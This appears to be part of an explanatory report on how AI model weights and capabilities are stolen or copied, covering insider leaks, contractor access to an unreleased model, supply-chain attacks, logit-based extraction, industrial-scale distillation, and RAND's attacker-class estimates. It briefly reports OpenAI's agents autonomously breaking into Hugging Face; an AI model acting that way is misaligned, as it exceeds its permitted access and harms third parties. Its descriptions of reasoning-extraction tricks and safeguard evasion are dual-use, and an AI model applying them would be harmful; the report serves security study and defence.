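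On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years.

Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they do little to address the judge's objection.

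After the ruling, this case is hard to defend as an example of Chinese state espionage against AI companies, though people often cite it as one. It does show that an employee with ordinary access could copy secrets about AI infrastructure for about a year and keep his job for months afterwards. A government that recruited such an employee would have the same opportunity.

### Two leaks of model weights

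Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on the forum 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which takes roughly three hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then the files had spread too widely to recall.

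In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a lower-precision copy of an older Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leak.

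These are the two leaks that RAND cited, and neither was state theft as far as anyone knows. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the weights, and someone then leaked them publicly. A spy agency would have had good reason not to publish stolen weights, because doing so gives the model to every rival and reveals the theft to the victim. Any government could still download both models once they were public.

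Sharing weights with many people is risky even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. Suppose a developer gives a model to 500 people and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. The same calculation applies to employees, although a company can watch its own staff more closely than it can watch researchers at other institutions.

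### Contractors and Mythos Preview

In the 2026 case at Anthropic, a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which hire people to write and rate answers for training, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, and the contractors did not reach customer data or break into Anthropic's core networks. Their access ran through a vendor's systems, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

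Journalists had described what may be the same incident in April. A group from an online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly, and proved it with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. To work out where the model was, the group combined this member's login with information from a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story came out, according to Fortune (2026).

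Both accounts involve Mythos Preview, a contractor and a vendor's systems in the same month, so they probably describe one incident. They differ on whether the intruders used a software flaw or an existing login, and on what kind of work the contractor did. Two groups may have gained access separately, which would be worse for Anthropic.

Neither account indicates that a government was involved, but a government could have used the same route. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who used Anthropic's feedback platforms. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. It was referring to people who want help with biological weapons, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to have found it harder to get someone hired.

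### Using a model without possessing it

The contractors could use Mythos Preview, but they never had its weights. Because the model stayed on servers that Anthropic had approved, the company could limit and record their use, and could end it by cancelling the key. Someone who has the weights can examine them, retrain the model and give copies to others, and the developer cannot stop them.

This control only helps a developer that uses it. Anthropic contained the breach quickly after the tip, but had not known about it for weeks beforehand. Mythos Preview was also running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. During those two weeks the contractors had a powerful model with fewer safeguards and nobody stopping them, which is some of what a thief gets by copying the weights.

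After a key is cancelled, the intruder still has everything the model produced. A state could have used two weeks of access to find flaws in an enemy's software. It could also train its own model on the answers. American agencies accuse six Chinese firms of doing this with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Unauthorised access is usually a much smaller loss than theft of the weights, but how much smaller depends on how long the access lasts and what the intruder wants.

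Kyars (2026), a blogger, argues that leading AI developers are turning into access-control companies, because they now have to guard vendor accounts, test dashboards and contractors as well as the weights. The Mythos case fits this argument well, since the weights seem to have stayed safe throughout, while the ability to use the model leaked through people Anthropic had never interviewed.

### Poisoned packages and shared suppliers

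Mercor seems to have been the victim of a supply-chain attack. Kyars, citing the news site Cybernews, writes that the company confirmed it was affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software package that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in one format. Attackers claimed to have taken terabytes of source code, databases and data about Mercor's VPN.

If these accounts are right, someone tampered with the LiteLLM package, which exposed Mercor, a training supplier whose information about Anthropic's practices then helped a forum group find Mythos Preview, an unreleased model. Anthropic could have been harmed this way without installing the compromised version of LiteLLM itself. The evidence here for the link between LiteLLM and Mercor is a blogger's summary of a news report, and the evidence for the link between Mercor and Mythos Preview is an anonymous source.

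A poisoned package can spread quickly. An AI company's code may rely on hundreds of free packages written by strangers, and each of these may rely on others. When a programmer or an automated system sets up a machine, an installer downloads the packages from a public index, often taking the newest version. An attacker who takes over a package maintainer's account can publish a new version containing a few lines of malicious code. Every machine that installs this version then runs the code with the permissions of the person or program that installed it.

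The extra code usually searches the machine for passwords and access keys and sends them to the attacker, who can then log in as a legitimate user. A package like LiteLLM is an especially good target because programs that use it normally hold keys to several AI services.

In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the name of a component of PyTorch, the software many laboratories use to train neural networks. The installer gave the public index priority over PyTorch's own, so for about five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux in the usual way received the malicious package. It collected files from users' home folders, including login keys. The attack did not affect the stable version, which probably spared most large training runs.

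A compromised software package can expose several AI laboratories at once, either because they all install it or because they share a supplier that did. A company can reduce the first risk by keeping its own checked copies of packages and by waiting some days before accepting new versions, since outsiders often find malicious code quickly. The second risk is harder to control because the company would have to know what its suppliers install. These attacks are attractive to states because one successful operation could give access to several AI developers that they would otherwise have to attack separately.

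### Which breaches become public

Stolen logins, careless suppliers and trusted people who abuse their access account for nearly all of these cases. States may also use more advanced methods against AI companies. A breach becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody then talks about it, and both are probably less likely for advanced attacks.

Differences in detection and disclosure can greatly distort the public record. Suppose AI companies suffer 100 ordinary breaches and 100 quiet ones by skilled state hackers. If they notice half of the ordinary breaches and disclose 40% of those, the public hears of 20. If they notice a tenth of the quiet ones and disclose 20% of those, the public hears of 2, and might think ordinary breaches were ten times as common. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them with real ones.

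How these cases came to light also gives little reason to think that companies catch most intruders. Microsoft and Google found their own breaches, but Anthropic needed a tip, and the Meta and Mistral leaks became known when the leakers posted the files. Disclosure also depended on the company's circumstances. Microsoft, a listed company with duties to its investors, published within a week, while OpenAI, which was privately owned, said nothing publicly until its staff talked to a reporter. After Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off on its feedback platforms for eleven months, it wrote that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

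The Microsoft intrusion, now nearly three years old, still seems to be the clearest confirmed case of a state breaking into a company that builds leading AI models. In the newer break-ins that drew the most attention, Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI while hunting for bugs, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*.

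There is at least one suspected breach of a data-centre operator. In June 2025 Nextgov/FCW reported that American officials had listed Digital Realty, a large operator, as potentially compromised by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The listing does not confirm a breach, and even a confirmed intrusion into an operator's office network would not mean that the hackers had reached its customers' machines.

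## Copying a model through its public interface

Even if an AI company keeps every intruder away from its weights, each of the millions of answers it sends out a day reveals a little about the model. Outsiders can use these answers for distillation, which copies the model's abilities without revealing any weights, or for extraction, which calculates some of the actual weights. The best-known extraction experiment recovered only a very small part of a commercial language model, and distillation is a much bigger problem for AI companies.

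### Calculating weights from answers

A language model writes one token at a time. Its earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of numbers, and its final layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has *h* numbers, then

scores = **W** × list

where **W** is a table of weights with one row for each token and *h* columns. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 8,192. Every set of 32,000 scores it can produce is therefore a blend of the same 8,192 patterns, the columns of **W**.

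Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to build an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The attacker collects the scores for many random prompts and counts how many sets it takes before every new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. That count is *h*, the width of the model. The scores also reveal **W**, except that each recovered column is an unknown weighted sum of the true columns.

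OpenAI showed users only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not every token's score. It also let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, which helps developers keep a model's output to a required format. By combining the two features, the researchers could raise other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and work out their scores.

With OpenAI's permission, researchers recovered the whole final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in queries. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were exactly right.

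This attack is cheap but recovers only a small part of a model. At LLaMA's dimensions, the final layer holds about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4%, and it can't generate text without the other layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it, because the steps between those layers are not simple multiplications. A state that wants to run a stolen model would gain almost nothing from this attack, though a competitor might want to know the model's width, which hints at its total size.

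The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces. Removing the score adjustment would stop the attack but take a useful tool from developers. Letting developers use either the adjustment or the probabilities in a request, but not both, makes the attack about ten times as expensive and is less of a loss to them. A company can also add random noise to the probabilities, which makes them less accurate for everyone. Most people would not notice any of these changes, since ordinary chat uses neither feature.

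### Training on another model's answers

To distil a model, a developer collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the established model (the *teacher*) and stores the answers. The developer discards the bad answers, sometimes after asking the teacher to grade them, and then trains its own model (the *student*) to give the same answers to the same prompts. The student can have a different architecture, and its weights need not resemble the teacher's.

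*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes a small controlled experiment in which researchers trained copies of commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, starting from BERT, a freely available language model. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare meanings. The copies mimicked the originals accurately and cost little to make. Embedding models are easy to copy because each answer is a long list of numbers and the task is narrow, so the result is weak evidence of how well someone could copy a general assistant.

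For general assistants, the most valuable training data is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which a student model could reach by luck or by a bad method. If the teacher model also provides 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the student has much more to imitate and can learn how to reach the answer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distillers collect prompts, reasoning and answers together. They also give a model draft reasoning to criticise and improve, which reveals how it approaches a problem.

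The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's distillation experiments, which suggest that a student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything.

### The American advisory of September 2026

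In their advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named the six Chinese companies they accuse: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that the campaigns began in late 2024 or earlier and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. They call distillation a legitimate technique but object to the campaigns' scale, evasion and breach of the American companies' terms.

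OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. The advisory describes a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", which pass on requests from Chinese customers through accounts that appear to be outside China. Chinese AI companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, since a flat monthly fee can cost less than paying for each token. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

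The agencies judge that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the advisory contains no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated anything. A government may know that its companies are breaking a foreign firm's rules and let them. On the published evidence, these are commercial campaigns that the Chinese state probably tolerated, a much weaker claim than state-sponsored theft.

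Some of the advisory's details also look wrong. It says DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list and the dates cannot both be right. This doesn't refute the general accusation, which Anthropic supports with much more detail.

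### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic attributes campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies. Five are also named in the advisory, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gives totals for five of the seven, counted in exchanges (a request and its answer). These totals cover periods of very different lengths, so the daily averages calculated from them here allow a fairer comparison.

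| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

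Anthropic calls the Alibaba campaign the largest it has measured. It says operators affiliated with Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and used the responses to train versions of the company's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign ran to nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

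The totals have grown quickly. In February, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies, while Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026), published on 24 June, reports that Anthropic told US senators that month that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April. Even at 3 million a day from then until the end of July, Alibaba would have reached only about 140 million. Unless the June count stopped well before the article was published, Anthropic must later have traced older traffic to Alibaba as well.

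Traffic is hard to trace to a single company because some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but nobody outside Anthropic can check them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It may have had unusually good evidence about Alibaba, because it says Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build their training systems.

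Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and keeping at least some of its answers for training. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, including one from a user who had uploaded surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu and who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded work on a Chinese police system. If this is true, it is evidence against the Chinese state having directed the campaigns, since the state is unlikely to have chosen to send its own security data to an American company.

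### Denials and the dispute over terms

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June either. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the research institute of SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian says distillation is common across the industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to hold China back.

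The day after the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce answered in the companies' place. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, and described the ban on users in certain countries as an unfair term imposed by companies with too much market power. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

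The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines did not need fake accounts. The example shows that distillation is normal, but does not excuse the methods that the advisory describes.

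Those methods more clearly break a contract than a law. When Anthropic first accused three Chinese companies in February, it cited its terms of service and regional restrictions, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company that agrees not to train a competing model on Claude's answers and then trains one anyway has breached its contract. The answers are harder to classify as stolen property, because Anthropic sends them to the customer willingly and the law on who owns a machine's output is unsettled. But if the proxies use stolen credit cards and other people's access keys, as Anthropic says, that is fraud regardless of what happens to the answers.

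### Defences and what they cost honest users

A developer can ask users to prove who they are. Anthropic does this when it sees signs of resale or use from countries it does not serve, and bans accounts that fail. Honest users have to hand over identity documents to keep a service they already pay for. The proxy services already use false identities, so the checks probably make accounts more expensive for them without cutting off their supply.

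Rate limits are simpler, but a distiller can get around them by spreading requests over more accounts. A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have forced the Alibaba campaign to use about 30,000 accounts at its peak, roughly the number of fake accounts Anthropic had already reported in earlier campaigns. The same cap would make the model useless to a software company whose programs call it thousands of times a day.

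Looking for patterns across accounts is therefore more promising than limiting each account. The advisory suggests watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate. It also recommends that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers pool their observations, which means sharing data about innocent customers too.

Even a very accurate detector would flag many honest users, because distillers are rare. Suppose 5,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of those accounts but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 4,750 distiller accounts and about 10,000 honest ones.

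These mistakes matter more if the company also follows the advisory's suggestion to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The secrecy is meant to keep distillers from switching accounts. But a business deciding which model to buy may also open a new account and send it thousands of varied prompts. If the developer quietly weakens the answers, the business will think the model is worse than it is and, unlike a banned customer, won't know there is anything to appeal. SecureWorld notes that, now that the advice is public, any heavy user may wonder whether this is happening to them.

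Hiding the reasoning protects the most valuable data directly. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so users can no longer check each step. This is a drawback for a programmer looking for the cause of a mistake. Anthropic also stops new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to a piece of reasoning, because distillers used such edits to make Claude reveal the reasoning. Some honest developers edit conversations too, for example to shorten them.

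This defence is also imperfect. Anthropic says one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different trick to extract its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to turn Claude's coded references to its reasoning back into the full text. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that Xint, a security research group, found a similar flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one of the company's models to another.

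Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A strong defence on one model may therefore just lead distillers to switch to a less protected one, which gives companies a good reason to share information.

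### How much copying has achieved

Outsiders can clearly copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Developers distil their own models because distillation works, and the Chinese companies probably would not have put so much effort into collecting useless data. It is much less clear how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from American models.

Many of the counted exchanges were not training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs to answer customers. The total is also small compared with a model's training data. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges come to about 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using for the first stage of training V3. Distilled answers therefore can't have replaced most of the training text, but they could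 still matter a great deal in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks from far less data.

China's Ministry of Commerce argued in July 2026 that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*). This is a fair point against the view that the companies only copy, since a weak laboratory could not turn another model's answers into a strong model within weeks. But a laboratory that already has a good model and switches within a day to training on a new model's answers could benefit quickly.

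The US government's advisory calls distillation the critical core of Chinese AI development. But in April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also doubted that companies relying on distillation could keep up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The two positions are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if Chinese models get most of their abilities from distillation but remain clearly worse than the originals. Neither came with a measurement.

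The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without them. The accused companies could do this but have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic could run a rough version by training an open-weight Chinese model on Claude's answers. The company says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report does not give their size.

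## Expert estimates of which attacks states can carry out

Attackers have other ways to obtain a model besides distillation and extraction. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors and estimates how likely five classes of attacker are to succeed with each. The researchers asked experts for their judgment because too few state attacks on AI companies are public to calculate these odds from past cases.

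The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The others were six government national security specialists, six people from the information security industry and two experts on insider threats. The researchers also looked for published evidence of each attack being used on a real system. Where they found none, they kept the attack on the list if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several vouched that it had been used in secret.

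The experts first gave their own estimates. In later rounds they saw the researchers' tentative scores and suggested changes, and some then debated the scores at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the researchers encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. The researchers call each published score a conceptual "center of mass". It is not an average of 32 answers, and their table does not show how many people contributed to it.

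If an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times, the researchers disregarded the opinion. This is sensible, but it can only correct scores that are too low, because a lack of known cases doesn't prove that a score is too high.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes *operational capacity* categories, OC1 to OC5. Each includes everything the classes below it can do.

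| Class | RAND's name for it | People and time | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the company |
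| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

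The classes describe operations rather than countries, so a powerful state might run an OC4 operation against one AI company and an OC5 operation against another. Nevo and colleagues think the strongest states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An AI company that wants to know which class it faces therefore has to guess how high a priority it is for a foreign government.

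OC3 awkwardly groups criminal gangs with insiders such as disgruntled researchers, who usually have far less hacking skill but can already open the files. The category includes both because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight ways in

The attack vectors fall into nine categories, four of which cover ordinary hacking. Attackers can run unauthorised code by exploiting a flaw in a machine's software. Someone used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. Attackers can also compromise existing credentials, such as passwords. In 2015, hackers sent deceptive emails to staff at a Ukrainian power distributor, stole their logins and gained control of part of the country's grid.

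Undermining the access control system means attacking whatever checks those logins. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Attackers can also bypass the main security system by finding an unguarded copy of the data. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data to the public by using an access token that opened too many files. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes.

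Another category of attacks is specific to AI. It includes extraction, distillation, prompts that trick a model into running code, and attacks on flaws in the software that AI companies build on. Attackers exploited several flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, to compromise models and steal computing power for mining cryptocurrency.

The remaining categories rely less on hacking the target's software. *Nontrivial access to data or networks* includes wiretaps and ways into *air-gapped* computers, which have no connection to the internet. ESET, a security company, identified 17 sets of malicious software that used USB devices to cross such gaps over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. RAND's examples of *unauthorised physical access* include thieves who posed as night cleaners at a Japanese bank's London office and installed devices that record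 keystrokes.

In one *supply-chain attack*, hackers tampered with SolarWinds software, affecting Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several American government departments. *Human intelligence* means recruiting, pressuring or planting people. Cuba recruited Ana Montes because she opposed American policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade.

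Nevo and colleagues collected hundreds of such cases. These are the most reliable part of their work, because a single documented case proves that an attack is possible even if the scores are inaccurate. It doesn't show how often the attack works or whether it would work on a guarded AI cluster.

### What the scores measure

A score of 1 means that an operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each higher score covers the next 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The target is a hypothetical average technology company with only basic, widely available protection, plus any particular defence that the attack is meant to defeat, such as tamper-resistant hardware.

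An attack counts as successful if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. A theft may require several successful attacks in a row, so its overall chance of success can be much lower than the score for any single attack. For example, three independent attacks with an 80% chance of success each would all succeed about 51% of the time.

The scores also depend partly on whether an attacker would be willing to carry out the attack. The researchers think a state's soldiers could seize a data centre fairly easily, but they give this attack only a 2 for OC5 because the victim's country would probably retaliate. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance rather than inability, and a war or coup could quickly remove that reluctance. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country.

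The table below gives some of the scores. Its last nine rows are the attacks that score 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for a state.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
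| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting a trained agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining financial or legal leverage over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
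| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels (signals that equipment leaks) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deliberate backdoors in security products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*Securing AI Model Weights* is inconsistent about how many attacks only states can carry out. Its text gives eight and its summary about a dozen, but nine rows of its table meet that description. Most of the nine involve people or equipment close to the target. A company that has prepared only for hackers may not have considered them.

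Criminal gangs are still formidable by these estimates. Of the 38 attacks, a gang (OC3) has at least a 60% chance of success with 13, an ordinary state operation (OC4) with 18, and a top-priority state operation (OC5) with 29. By this count, the gap between gangs and ordinary state operations (5 attacks) is less than half the gap between ordinary and top-priority state operations (11 attacks).

The number of feasible attacks depends on the threshold. RAND considers an attack feasible, and worth defending against, if its score is above 1. By that standard, OC3 attackers can use 29 of the attacks, OC4 attackers 37 and OC5 attackers all 38. An ordinary state operation therefore differs from a gang's mainly in having more attacks available, many of them with a poor chance of success. A top-priority operation has a good chance of success with most of them.

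States don't always need the attacks that only they can carry out. Iran's hackers entered Albania's network through a software flaw that already had a patch, and RAND estimates that even amateurs have a 40–60% chance of succeeding with this kind of attack.

### Why one attempt is the wrong thing to count

Each score describes a single operation, but a state can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attack with the lowest score can therefore still be a serious danger to a company that faces it every month.

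This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that one company in five has a weakness that lets the attack succeed every time, and that the attack always fails against the others. The average chance is still 20%, but a state gains nothing by attacking the same company more than once. If it attacks ten companies once each, it again has an 89% chance of getting into at least one.

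Real attacks probably fall between these cases. A company that survives one attempt may well survive the next, but new staff and new software keep creating weaknesses. A state may also be satisfied with a model from any of five leading developers. If it made one attempt on each, with a 20% chance of success each time, it would have a 67% chance of at least one success.

### Where the experts disagreed

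The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 attackers, and about attacks that involve spies, suppliers, physical access to buildings or unusual ways into a network. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers and methods that matter most to a company worried about attacks by states.

Experts disagreed particularly about side channels, which are signals such as power use, sound and radio emissions that unintentionally reveal information about what a computer is doing. An attacker nearby can sometimes record them. Many people think these signals carry data far too slowly for an attacker to steal a whole model, but the attacker may need only the weights' decryption key, which can be as short as 256 bits. How serious a threat an expert considers side channels depends partly on which of these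 thefts they have in mind.

The experts also disagreed about whether states have direct access to many zero-days, or unpatched flaws. A company with several layers of defence can probably cope with an attacker who knows two such flaws, but an attacker who knows 50 may have one for every layer, including the software meant to detect attacks. Nevo and colleagues cite a Chinese law that requires people who find such flaws to report them to the state, and a US government process for deciding whether to disclose flaws or keep them for its own use. The law and the process make large stockpiles plausible, but they don't show how many flaws either state holds.

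Most experts agreed that nobody knew much about attacks specific to AI. Their estimates of how hard model extraction is ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The experiment on OpenAI's models recovered at most one layer, which supports the sceptics if the aim is to steal a whole model.

RAND gave distillation a score of 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5. Two years later, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The scores now look too low if success means collecting useful training data, but they may still be about right if it means producing a model as good as the original.

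Experience with ordinary hacking is probably a poor guide here. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) sort the weaknesses of generative AI systems into 31 classes and find that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws.

### Too low or too high?

Nevo and colleagues warn that their scores may understate the threat. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States can also be far ahead of public research. For example, academics discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break codes, in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974, and the National Security Agency already knew about it by then.

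Individual flaws can also stay secret for years. In an earlier RAND study, the median time between a hacker discovering a zero-day and an outsider discovering it was five years.

The scores mostly assume that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government is willing to send police or spies into its offices would find it much harder to protect its weights. RAND does not score that case separately.

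Some scores may also be too high for a leading AI company. Such a company may be much better protected than the average technology company the experts had to imagine, though RAND deliberately left that difference out of the scores. People who work in security may also overestimate threats, because they spend their days looking for them and their budgets depend on them. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the study, worked at Pattern Labs, the security-testing firm now called Irregular.

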